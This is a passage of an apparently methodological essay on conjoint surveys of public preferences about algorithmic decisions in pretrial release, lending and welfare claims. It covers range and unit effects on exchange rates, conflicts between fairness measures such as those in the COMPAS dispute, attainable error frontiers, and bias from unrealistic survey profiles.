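The break-even point also varies between people. In the pretrial survey, Republicans chose the human 12.7 points more often than the algorithm, and Democrats 4.5 points more often. Respondents who believed that real algorithms are fairer than judges and better at keeping crime low chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Those who believed that judges are better on both counts chose the human 63% of the time. These beliefs should have mattered little if everyone had believed the stated rates, so some respondents may have doubted them. But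 the survey asked about beliefs only after the choices, so the choices may also have influenced the beliefs.

### A factor made from two others

The gap between groups is a derived factor, because the researcher calculates it from two attributes that respondents see. A decision-maker can't change the gap without changing at least one of the false positive rates, so its effect is hard to consider on its own. For pretrial release, the full equation is

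support = constant − 0.011 × crime − 0.006 × white − 0.008 × minority − 0.002 × |minority − white|

The vertical bars make the difference positive whichever rate is higher. If the minority rate is already higher, raising it by one point also widens the gap, so the response falls by 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010. If the minority rate is lower, raising it by one point narrows the gap, so the response falls by only 0.008 − 0.002 = 0.006. The response therefore has a kink where the two rates are equal. It has a kink in the same place as the white rate changes, falling by 0.008 per point when that rate is higher and by 0.004 when it is lower.

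This changes how much error respondents would trade between the groups. To lower the minority false positive rate by one point, they would accept a rise of about 2.5 points in the white rate when minority defendants face more wrongful detention (0.010/0.004), but only 0.75 points when white defendants face more (0.006/0.008). The published coefficients have so few digits that the 2.5 could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7, but the loan coefficients give a similar figure of 2.4.

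How a gap is closed matters to a developer. Suppose an algorithm wrongly detains 20% of low-risk white defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants, and its crime rate stays the same.

| Way of closing the gap | White rate | Minority rate | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the minority rate | 20% | 20% | +20 points |
| Move both rates to the middle | 30% | 30% | +6 points |
| Raise the white rate | 40% | 40% | −8 points |

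All three changes remove the same 20-point gap, which accounts for 4 points of support each time. The rest comes from the changes in the false positive rates themselves. These respondents would reject equality achieved by detaining more innocent people, whereas a public that cared only about equality would like all three changes equally.

A plot of each attribute on its own would not reveal the kink, because it averages over the other group's rate and the kink sits at a different point for every value of that rate. The averaging smooths the kink into a slight curve. In the equation above, the slope for minority false positives would change gradually from 0.006 at a rate of 10% to 0.010 at 50%, and the middle of the curve would be only about 2 percentage points above a straight line between its ends. So a researcher can find roughly linear curves, as Bansak and Paulson did, even when the surface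 has a kink. To find the kink, the researcher has to suspect that the gap matters and include it in the model.

Conversely, a regression with linear terms for the two rates and a term for the gap between them could show a gap effect even if nobody cared about equality. This could happen if each extra false positive bothered people more than the last, because very high and very low rates tend to produce large gaps. Curvature can't explain the whole effect here, because both curves would have to be flat or rising near 10% and more than twice as steep as average near 50%, and the plots don't show that.

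No amount of extra data from this design could determine how much of the surface reflects concern about fairness, because different preferences can produce the same predictions. Suppose respondents mind wrongful detention equally for both groups, with a penalty of 0.007 a point. They also dislike a gap between the groups, with a penalty of 0.003 a point when it disadvantages minorities and 0.001 when it disadvantages white people. The total penalty for an extra point of minority false positives is then 0.007 + 0.003 = 0.010 when that rate is higher and 0.007 − 0.001 = 0.006 when it is lower, exactly as before, and every other prediction is also unchanged. But removing a 20-point gap against minorities would now be worth 0.060, or as much as cutting both false positive rates by a little over four points instead of three. This ambiguity matters to a commentator who wants to say how much the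 public values fairness, though not to a developer who uses the whole equation.

Another, simpler objection to Bansak and Paulson's finding is that the profiles showed the two false positive rates but not the difference between them. Some respondents may have cared about equality but not done the subtraction. The researchers left the difference out deliberately, to see whether respondents would consider it without a prompt. The survey's introduction had explained that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about "fairness and race-based discrimination", and respondents had to correctly answer a question about what false positives are.

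Bansak and Paulson also tested the objection by comparing respondents who spent more and less time on the survey, and those with and without a college degree. If mental effort had suppressed the gap's effect, the effect should have been larger among people who took more time or had more education. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the objection, but time and education are rough measures of whether someone compares two numbers in a table. If hardly anyone in either group made the comparison, the effect would be small in both. Bansak and Paulson accept that they don't know how people would have responded to a displayed gap. When asked directly, about a quarter of respondents named equality as their top priority. Showing the difference as a fourth row to a random half of respondents would test the objection properly, though the extra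 row might itself make fairness seem more important.

### What many values cost

A wide spread of values makes a straight slope less precise. The variance of an estimated slope is

noise / (number of profiles × variance of the values shown)

so a design is more precise when the values are further from their mean. Let the range have width R. If half the profiles have the lowest value and half the highest, every value is R/2 from the mean and the variance is R²/4. If the values are spread evenly over the range, many lie near the middle and the variance is only R²/12. The even spread therefore needs three times as many profiles for the same precision, or has a margin of error about 1.7 times as large with the same number.

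With k equally spaced values, the ratio is 3(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 2.5 for the 11 loan values and 2.9 for the 41 pretrial values. Bansak and Paulson had 4,784 respondents in the pretrial survey. If they had shown only 10% and 50%, they could have estimated their straight-line effects just as precisely with about 1,700 respondents, but they could not have checked whether the effects were straight.

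Detecting a bend requires values in the middle of the range, but not necessarily many different ones. The table compares four designs, with the best design in each column set to 1.

| Values shown | Profiles needed to estimate a slope | Profiles needed to estimate a quadratic bend | Can reveal an unexpected shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two extremes, half each | 1 | impossible | no |
| The two extremes and the midpoint, a third each | 1.5 | 1 | no |
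| An even spread | 3 | 2.5 | yes |
| Half at the extremes, half evenly spread | 1.5 | 1.4 | yes, with fewer profiles |

If the researcher knows that any bend will be a smooth quadratic, three levels are better than an even spread on both counts. The reason to use many values is to find a shape that nobody predicted, or to learn about every setting a developer might choose. The mixed design in the last row is a reasonable compromise because it estimates a slope as precisely as three levels do and still spreads half the profiles across the range. However, it shows extreme systems more often than they are likely to occur, which can change the average effects of attributes that interact with this one.

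### Thresholds and interactions

Drawing a factor from many values reveals a sharp threshold only if the sample is large. In the pretrial survey, each whole number appeared in about 2,300 profiles, so the average for one value had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With the same 41 values, a survey the size of Wang and colleagues' hiring study would have about 750 profiles per value and a margin of 3.6 points. A researcher who doesn't know where the threshold is must also search the 40 steps between neighbouring values, and about two of them will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

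A smooth average also doesn't show that individuals lack thresholds. Suppose every resident rejects any system that wrongly refuses more than a certain number of claimants, and these limits are spread evenly from 10 to 50. Within that range, each extra refusal reduces support by the same small amount, so average support falls in a straight line. A city can use that line to forecast total support, but not to conclude that an individual resident would accept a few more refusals in return for a shorter wait, because a resident already at their limit would not.

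Interactions between two continuous factors require even more profiles. To estimate how the slope for one factor changes with the level of another, a researcher who spreads the values of both evenly needs about nine times as many profiles as one who uses only the extremes, because the threefold increase applies to each factor. But a researcher who uses only the extremes again can't tell whether the slope changes gradually. Even the pretrial survey's 95,680 profiles averaged fewer than one and a half for each of the 68,921 possible combinations of its three rates. Any estimate of preferences across the full range of combinations therefore depends heavily on the model used to interpolate.

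### Machine-learned models of choice

Machine learning can fill those spaces without a formula chosen in advance. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared neural networks with a linear model that had no interactions. On 15 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare, the network predicted 78.9% of choices correctly, against 71.9% for the linear model. On a much smaller set of choices between cars, the network predicted 68.8% correctly, against 61.8%. But on the car data, the chance that the model scores a positive case above a negative one rose only from 0.659 to 0.661. The network ranked those cases hardly better than the linear model did, so most of its gain in accuracy there probably came from a different cutoff between yes and no.

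Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better estimates of how much each attribute affects stakeholders' preferences. The neural-network method in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* was good at finding important interactions when only a moderate number existed, but its performance on main effects was limited. A developer who wants to know how much one more point of error reduces support for a design needs the main effect first.

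Other methods look for groups of people with similar preferences. Researchers usually compare groups they have defined themselves, such as Democrats and Republicans, but each comparison uses only part of the sample, and making many comparisons produces some false findings. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, use a model to group respondents by their choices and characteristics. In a survey about immigrants, they found a group with relatively high prejudice who appeared to discriminate against people from countries such as Iraq. The model treats each attribute as a list of separate levels and merges levels with similar effects. To use it for an error rate with 41 values, a researcher would probably have to sort the values into bins first.

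Estimating a separate curve for each person is the hardest task. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, tested four models on simulated people who chose between options with four continuous attributes. The simulated people followed five decision rules, such as adding up weighted attributes, preferring a middle value, or deciding on the most important attribute that differed noticeably. No model was best for all of these people. With 10 to 100 choices per person, a model that adds up a smooth curve for each attribute had the best average score for three of the five rules. All four models improved with more choices.

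The model with smooth curves did very well in the simulations but poorly with real people. Cao and colleagues used a survey in which 822 people each made sixteen choices between electricity plans. They trained each model on ten of a person's choices and predicted the other six. The model with smooth curves usually got only three or four right, when guessing would get three. An ordinary logit with straight-line effects usually got five or six.

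Yet for 78% of people, the logit gave at least one choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This happens when some set of weights fits all ten training choices perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as the weights grow, so the software makes them enormous. Perfect fits are common in such small samples. Even if someone chose by tossing a coin, a model with four weights could match all ten answers about a quarter of the time. So although the logit could often predict which plan a person would choose next, the size of its weights meant little. A developer would need those sizes to calculate how much that person would give up for a more accurate system.

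## How ranges, units and baselines change the measured exchange rate

An exchange rate is useful to a city only if it holds outside the survey that produced it. Surveys about AI systems, and experiments on other subjects, give reasons to doubt economists' usual assumption that it does. Under that assumption, someone who knows what a week's wait is worth to them should give the same answer whether the survey offers savings of up to three weeks or up to six.

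### Faster but less accurate welfare decisions

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, measured one trade-off in three surveys. In each, an AI system decides on welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more people. In the first survey, 987 Americans rated 36 combinations of time saved and extra errors from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the second, 1,462 people in the United Kingdom rated 20 combinations on the same scale. In the third, a conjoint survey, 800 Americans made 30 choices between two AI systems. The exchange rates come from the roughly half of each sample who answered from their own point of view.

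| Survey | Present wait | Time saved | Extra wrongful rejections | Errors accepted, as published | Errors accepted per 1% of the wait saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ratings | 8 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks | 5% to 30% | 2.4 points per week | 2.4/12.5 = 0.19 |
| UK ratings | 4 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0% to 20% | 5 points per week | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| US conjoint | 40 working days | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% | 0.2 points per 1% | 0.2 |

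The last column is not in the paper. For the two rating surveys, it is the weekly rate divided by one week's share of the present wait, which is 12.5% in the first survey and 25% in the second.

All three rates come to about 0.2 points per 1% of waiting time saved, although a week seems to be worth twice as many errors in the United Kingdom as in the United States. Respondents may therefore have judged savings by proportion, so that cutting the wait by a quarter looked equally good whether it saved one week or two.

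In a city where claimants now wait 16 weeks, saving one week would justify 1.25 more wrongful refusals per hundred if people judge by proportion, but 2.4 more at the American weekly rate. Proportional judgement may be a poor guide to claimants' interests, because a week's rent costs the same however long the original wait, and the last weeks of a long wait may be the hardest as savings run out.

However, the three matching figures are weaker evidence for proportional judgement than they appear. Forty working days is eight weeks, so the two American surveys had the same current wait, and people who put a fixed value on each week would also have given matching answers. Only the comparison between the American and British ratings tests the idea, and those surveys differed in other ways. The American survey was about an unnamed social benefit and the British one was about Universal Credit. The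 British sample also included more claimants, although this should have lowered the value of speed, since claimants in the conjoint survey cared less about it than other people did.

The researchers didn't predict the pattern either. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of the paper, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) call the American rating results exploratory because they had not preregistered that study. They had expected people in the British study to value a week at less than five points of error.

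Another explanation is that the first weeks saved are worth more than later ones. The British survey covered savings of 0 to 3 weeks and the American one 1 to 6. If the value of a saving grew with its square root, the average slope would be about twice as steep in the British survey, even if the present wait had no effect. The conjoint results count against this. Averaged over claimants and non-claimants, a 10% saving raised the chance of choosing a system by 3.5 percentage points and a 50% saving raised it by 15, or 4.3 times as much. If value grew with the square root, the effect of the 50% saving would have been 2.2 times as large.

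The units of error cause a more serious problem. In the conjoint survey, a "10% higher chance of false rejection" meant a rate of 33% instead of 30%, an increase of three percentage points. The 0.2 in the table is therefore 0.06 percentage points of error, and a week off the wait is worth about 0.75 percentage points. Dong and colleagues treat "5% more false rejections" in the rating surveys as five percentage points. On that reading, the two American surveys disagree by a factor of three, and the three exchange rates match only if relative percentages and percentage points are treated as the same unit. Respondents may have reacted to the printed number without working out how many people it stood for, or the match may be a coincidence.

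### Crimes and unpaid loans

The survey by Bansak and Paulson suggests that the displayed range matters too. The rates ran from 0% to 10% for bank loans and from 10% to 50% for pretrial release, and one more percentage point affected respondents' choices about four times as much for bank loans. Multiplying each published slope by the width of its range gives the drop in support from the best value to the worst.

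| Factor | Pretrial release, over 40 points | Loans, over 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 44 points | 43 points |
| White false positive rate | 24 points | 26 points |
| Minority false positive rate | 32 points | 36 points |
| Gap between the false positive rates | 8 points | 8 points |

Respondents may have judged each rate by its place in the range, so that a 50% crime rate and a 10% default rate both looked like the worst possible result. Otherwise, the results would mean that people mind an unpaid loan four times as much as a crime, which would be odd. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two subjects, so the match isn't due to differences between the people asked.

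Yet the columns could match even if nobody judged by range. If each respondent looked at only one row of the table and always chose the decision-maker with the lower number, the chance of choosing a decision-maker would fall from almost 100% at the bottom of that row's range to almost zero at the top, whether the range covered 10 points or 40. If 44% of people looked only at the crime rate, 24% only at the white false positive rate and 32% only at the minority rate, the first three effects for pretrial release would come out almost exactly as published. We could not tell from these choices how much anyone minds one more crime.

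People could also be judging by proportion here. If defaults go from 5% to 6%, they rise by a fifth, while if crime goes from 30% to 31%, it rises by only a thirtieth.

The exchange rates between the displayed rates changed little, because all the ranges shrank together. A ten-point rise in the crime rate was worth a cut of about eight points in both false positive rates, and a ten-point rise in the default rate was worth a cut of about seven. Exchange rates can shift much more when only one range changes. Suppose people judge each change entirely by its size relative to the range shown, and a pretrial survey shows crime rates of 10% to 50% but false positive rates of only 0% to 10%. A ten-point rise in crime would then be worth a cut of about two points in both false positive rates instead of eight, and a developer would draw a very different conclusion about the same public.

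### Experiments that changed the range

Outside AI, researchers have tested for range effects by showing different people different levels of the same attribute. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, a paper on how people compare options, describes an experiment in which some participants saw apartments with commutes of 10 to 26 minutes and others saw apartments with commutes of 1 to 50 minutes. The difference in attractiveness between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute was smaller in the second group. The paper explains this by supposing that people stretch their scale of attractiveness over the values they have seen. The 16-minute difference covers all of the narrow range but only about a third of the wide one (16/49).

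Luisetti, Bateman and Turner (2011), in *Testing the fundamental assumption of choice experiments*, found a similar effect for distance. They asked people about new wetlands, showing each person one of two ranges of distance from home. The two versions gave inconsistent results, although they should have been consistent if people judged distance in absolute terms.

Most of the evidence concerns money. Economists use environmental surveys to calculate willingness to pay, which is an exchange rate between an attribute and its cost. *Revisiting cost vector effects in discrete choice experiments* (Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2019) reviewed seven earlier experiments in which groups saw different costs. Groups shown higher costs tended to have a higher willingness to pay, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

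Three of these experiments allow a rough check on whether people judge a cost only relative to the range of costs shown. Mørkbak and colleagues raised the highest price of a food product from 80 to 120 Danish kroner and kept the lowest at 20. This widened the range from 60 to 100 kroner, so if people judged only by range, each krone would count for 40% less and willingness to pay would rise by 67%. It rose by up to 68%. Hanley and colleagues tripled all the costs in a survey about river quality, which should have tripled the estimated benefits if people judged only by range, but the estimates were only about 1.8 times as high. The difference in willingness to pay was no longer significant once they allowed for how consistently each group answered.

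Carlsson and Martinsson added 200 Swedish kronor to every cost in a survey about power cuts. Willingness to pay rose even though the width of the cost range stayed the same, so the width can't explain the rise. Glenk and colleagues favour anchoring as the explanation, in which people who are unsure what something is worth take the displayed costs as a hint. In their own survey about restoring Scottish peatland, higher costs led to higher willingness to pay once they had allowed for respondents who followed a fixed strategy. They expect experience to weaken the effect. Few people have had to decide how bad a 10% false positive rate is, so surveys about AI may be especially prone to anchoring.

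These experiments make it likely that the display also affects exchange rates for AI systems, but they can't be used to predict by how much. They also can't show whether respondents in the welfare surveys judged a saving by its share of the wait or by its place in the range. The welfare results fit judgement by range almost as well as judgement by share of the wait, provided the range includes the practice examples. The British exchange rate was twice the American one. The American test cases covered 25 points of error and 5 weeks, or 5 points per week, and the British ones covered 20 points and 3 weeks, or 6.7 points per week. Those ranges alone predict a British rate only a third higher. But participants had first practised on more extreme examples, with up to 50% more errors in the American survey and 40% in the British one. With those included, the ranges predict a British rate 1.9 times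 the American one.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the present wait and the range independently. Suppose residents always see 0 to 20 extra wrongful refusals per hundred, and a computer assigns each resident to one of four versions. The table gives the extra refusals they would accept to save a week, assuming the answer in the first version is 2.5.

| Present wait | Largest saving shown | If a week has a fixed value | If people judge by share of the wait | If people judge by range |
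|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 weeks | 1 week | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

All four versions should end with the same few pairs of systems, with savings of no more than a week. Researchers could then compare answers to identical questions, and any difference between people with the same present wait would have to come from what they had seen earlier. Respondents who look at only one row would not distort this comparison, because they would answer the shared pairs the same way whichever range they had seen.

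### Importance scores and the number of levels

Importance scores are even more sensitive to the range than exchange rates are. An attribute's score is the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, as a share of the sum of these gaps across all attributes. In the invented benefit survey, ten more wrongful refusals lower utility by 1.39 units and having a caseworker raises it by 0.69, so the error rate's importance is 67%. If the survey had shown 5 to 25 refusals instead of 5 to 15, and residents had valued each refusal as before, the error rate's importance would have been 80%.

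If residents judged entirely by range, the importance score would stay at 67%, but each refusal would have half its former weight, so a caseworker would be worth ten refusals instead of five. Widening one range therefore has to change either the importance score or the exchange rate, and it changes both if people partly adjust to the range.

De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008) point out in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments* that the number of levels should not matter if the range stays the same. Yet several early studies found that adding levels increased an attribute's measured importance. In a study of refrigerators, going from two levels of energy cost to four more than doubled its importance. De Wilde and colleagues attribute part of the effect to attention. An attribute with more levels changes more often from one pair to the next, which may make people notice it more.

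The number-of-levels effect seems weaker in modern choice surveys. In *Number of Levels Effect in CBC*, Orme and Hewett (2023) showed different people 2, 3, 4, 11 or 21 levels of the same attribute. The attribute was price in a survey about televisions and driving range in a survey about electric cars. Orme and Hewett work for Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint software.

| Number of levels | Importance of television price | Importance of driving range |
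|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

The television results are noisy. Each version had only 108 to 126 respondents after the researchers removed the 59% who failed a consistency check, and only the difference between 3 and 11 levels was significant. The car survey was larger and had better respondents. In that survey, going from 4 levels to 11 raised the importance of driving range from 50% to 57%, which increased its weight relative to the other two attributes combined by about a third (from 50/50 to 57/43).

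A survey that draws error rates from dozens of values and also includes yes-or-no features may therefore overstate how much people care about errors. This would not affect comparisons among Bansak and Paulson's three displayed rates, which all had the same number of values. Importance did not rise further between 11 and 21 values, so a researcher already using 11 can probably add more without making the problem worse.

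### Words, numbers and misread percentages

Studies of medical AI differ on how much accuracy matters. Ploug and colleagues found that human involvement and explainability mattered more than accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues, also studying medical diagnosis, found that accuracy mattered most, as did Horvath and colleagues in a survey about visas and parking permits. The Ploug study described accuracy only as "equally good", "somewhat better" or "significantly better" than a doctor's judgement, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that these general descriptions might have made accuracy seem less important.

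The range may be a better explanation than the use of words. None of the systems in the Ploug study was worse than a doctor, so respondents could ignore accuracy without risking a bad diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues also described accuracy in words, but their levels ran from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, and that difference had a larger effect than a clinician's presence. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* used words as well. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse, and they still put accuracy first. To isolate the effect of using words, researchers would have to describe the same systems in words to one random group and in numbers to another.

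A researcher can calculate an exchange rate from numbers, but the result is meaningful only if respondents understand what each number refers to. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 800 of them are eligible. The AI wrongly refuses 80 eligible claimants and correctly refuses all 200 ineligible claimants. It has then wrongly refused 10% of eligible claimants and 8% of all claimants, and 29% of its refusals are wrong (80 out of 280). A respondent who is shown the 10% figure and takes it to be the share of refusals that are wrong will think the AI's refusals are much more reliable than they are.

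The pretrial survey had a similar ambiguity. Bansak and Paulson explain that their "crime rate" corresponds to a false negative rate, the share of dangerous defendants whom the decision-maker wrongly releases. If 20 in 100 defendants would commit a crime when released, a false negative rate of 30% means 6 crimes per 100 defendants. But the survey defined the rate as a percentage "of defendants", so a respondent could easily picture 30. That respondent would be weighing five times as many crimes as the researchers' definition implies, and the measured exchange rate between crime and wrongful detention would be wrong by the same factor.

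Changing an attribute's units can affect the results even when the facts stay the same, as when an eight-week wait is described as 56 days or 1,344 hours. *Tipping the Scale*, a study of how conjoint surveys present attributes, found that as an attribute was restated in larger numbers, its apparent importance first rose and then fell. The perceived difference between its values followed the same pattern. Saving a week might therefore seem like more when expressed as 7 days than as 1 week, but that advantage could disappear when it is expressed as 168 hours.

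### What researchers can do

Researchers have to choose a range for a continuous factor, but they can choose one that matches the decision. *Patients' preferences for primary health care*, a review of choice experiments, warns that appointment waits of 0, 1 and 2 days would probably give different results from waits of 1, 3 and 5 days. It advises using realistic levels and avoiding extreme ones. If the systems a city could buy would wrongly refuse between 4 and 12 eligible claimants in 100, the survey should cover that range and not much more. The exchange rate may still depend on the range, but the range will match the city's options.

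Giving attributes similar numbers of levels reduces the other distortion. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on designing choice experiments, warns that attributes with more levels than the rest can seem more important. The tutorial aimed for at least three levels per attribute, and Orme and Hewett recommend at least four for quantities. A yes-or-no feature has only two levels, so researchers who compare one with an error rate could show a random part of the sample fewer error rates and check whether the comparison changes.

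A survey can make percentages clearer by stating the current error rate and giving the change as a number of people, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons does in the survey about children at risk. The welfare conjoint survey showed both the relative change and the resulting rate. Respondents are less likely to misread such wording, but those who know the current rate can still judge a change as a proportion of it. To measure that tendency, a researcher has to vary the stated rate between groups.

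Glenk and colleagues recommend building a test of the range into the survey itself, and some health researchers already do so. In *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany*, the plan for a survey about digital treatments, the highest monthly cost is €10 more for half the participants than for the other half. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* used a highest chance of infection of 25% in one version and 35% in the other. If people judge risk in absolute terms, the 35% level should put them off more than the 25% level does. If they react only to whether a level is the worst in the survey, the two should have the same effect. However, this survey raised the top levels of four attributes at once, so changes in their weights could partly cancel out in an exchange rate. In a survey about AI, it would be better to change one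 range at a time.

A simpler check is to compare the estimate with the range the survey showed. Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should be suspicious when a survey with a highest cost of $100 produces a willingness to pay of several hundred dollars. Similarly, if a survey never showed a difference of more than 20 wrongful refusals per hundred, a city should distrust a result that residents would accept 40 more in return for a caseworker.

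Researchers should also publish the range and the baseline with the exchange rate. "2.4 percentage points of error per week" looks like a general fact about Americans. If the report instead says "2.4 percentage points of error for each week off an eight-week wait, in a survey offering savings of one to six weeks", an official in a city with a 16-week wait can see that the figure may not apply there.

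## From measured preferences to a setting that can be built

An exchange rate is how much of one attribute people would give up for more of another. It describes trades people would welcome, but a developer may not be able to make them. With the weights from Bansak and Paulson's pretrial survey, cutting the false positive rate for minority defendants from 40% to 20% raised support by 20 points, provided the crime rate stayed the same. A real court could rarely keep it the same, because to detain fewer harmless people it has to release more defendants whose risk is uncertain, and some of them will commit crimes. Each one-point rise in the crime rate reduces support by 1.1 points, so a rise of about 18 points would cancel the gain.

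Most surveys hide this problem because they vary attributes independently. In the pretrial survey, a respondent could see a judge with the lowest value on all three rates next to one with the highest. In a real system, changing one error rate usually changes the other and the gap between groups. A developer who wants a system that is easy to explain may also have to accept more errors.

### The attainable frontier

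Suppose an algorithm sorts 100 defendants into four risk groups, and its scores are right on average.

| Risk of committing a crime if released | Defendants | Would commit a crime | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 7.5% | 40 | 3 | 37 |

The court picks a threshold and detains everyone whose risk is above it.

| The court detains | Dangerous defendants released | Harmless defendants detained |
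|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% |
| The 80% group | 60% | 2.5% |
| The 80% and 30% groups | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone except the 7.5% group | 15% | 54% |
| Everybody | 0% | 100% |

These combinations lie on the attainable frontier, the set of best combinations a real system can reach, where improving one measure worsens another. The frontier curves because each lower threshold adds less dangerous people. Adding the 30% group prevents six crimes and detains 14 harmless people, while adding the 10% group prevents three crimes and detains 27 harmless people.

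A different programming technique doesn't help if the information about each person stays the same. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) considers every possible rule for turning a given set of facts into a yes-or-no decision. It proves that the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker come from thresholds on each person's probability of the outcome, with a separate threshold for each group where necessary. These combinations depend on the population, on what the decision-maker and the people affected value, and on the chosen measure of fairness. For some measures, the best rule favours people with a lower probability of success, such as loan applicants who are less likely to repay.

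Developers may not have the data needed to find the frontier. For example, a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this kind of missing outcome. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that earlier work assumed full knowledge of the population, and examines what happens when the developer has only a limited sample from each group. The estimated frontier therefore has a margin of error, as the survey weights do.

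With a finer score, the steps in the table become a smooth curve. A simple invented one is

crime rate × false positive rate = 500

The curve runs from a crime rate of 10% with a false positive rate of 50%, through 25% and 20%, to 50% and 10%. If a survey draws both rates evenly and independently from 10% to 50%, about a quarter of the combinations lie below the curve, and nobody could build those systems. Almost all the others lie above it, so a developer could build a system with both rates lower.

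### Why measures of fairness conflict

A gap in false positive rates is only one measure of unfairness. Another common standard, calibration, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. In the next example, the algorithm gives only two scores, 80% and 20%, and each matches the actual risk in both groups. The court detains everyone who scores 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
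|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50 people, 40 dangerous | 20 people, 16 dangerous |
| Score of 20% | 50 people, 10 dangerous | 80 people, 16 dangerous |
| Base rate (share who are dangerous) | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |

A harmless member of group A is more than three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of group B, although the score is equally reliable for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that links these quantities:

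FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of detained people who are dangerous, which is 80% in both groups here. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

This caused a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that the two findings are compatible because the groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the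 formula gives a false positive rate for Black defendants that is 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Its three conditions are that the score is calibrated, that harmless people have the same average score in both groups, and that dangerous people do too. In the example, harmless people average 32% in group A and 24% in group B. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

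Respondents in the pretrial survey could choose a decision-maker with equal false positive rates without learning how it had achieved them. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) show in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that a court that wants equal rates with the least harm to public safety must generally set a different detention threshold for each racial group. For example, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Some people who like equal rates may dislike unequal thresholds, and a survey could test this by making the threshold rule an attribute.

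### Averages over systems nobody could build

Impossible profiles can distort an AMCE only when an attribute's effect varies between profiles, because the AMCE then depends on how often each profile appears. For example, a city's survey might vary whether claimants get an explanation and how many of every 100 eligible claimants the system wrongly refuses. An explanation might add 4 points of support to a system with 5 wrongful refusals and 20 points to one with 15, because people want reasons more when mistakes are common.

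| Profiles with 5 refusals | Profiles with 15 refusals | AMCE of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12 points |
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 points |
| 20% | 80% | 16.8 points |

If four in five of the systems on the market make only 5 wrongful refusals, the city should expect an explanation to add 7.2 points on average, rather than the 12 points found by drawing both refusal levels equally often, as is usual. The difference of 4.8 points is the interaction (20 − 4 = 16) multiplied by the change in the share of profiles with 5 wrongful refusals (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3). The two averages would be the same if there were no interaction or if the share did not change.

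De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, derive this rule for any number of attributes. They found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 drew every level with equal probability. In a survey from one of those articles, about the gender of political candidates, two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators.

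With the original profiles, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by 0.09 percentage points. With profiles that resembled real legislators, it lowered support by 1.98 points for Republicans and raised it by 5.69 points for Democrats. Realistic profiles made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender hardly interacted with anything else. These figures come from simulated experiments built on a model of the original answers. When de la Cuesta and colleagues estimated the effects from the answers themselves, for both offices together, the signs were the same but neither effect was statistically significant.

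They suggest several remedies:

- Draw complete profiles as often as they occur in the real world. This requires data on how all the attributes combine.
- Draw each attribute separately, at its real frequency. This requires less data but gives the right average only if no three attributes interact.
- Draw the attribute of interest evenly and all the others from their real combinations. This is often more precise when the researcher cares about only one or two attributes.
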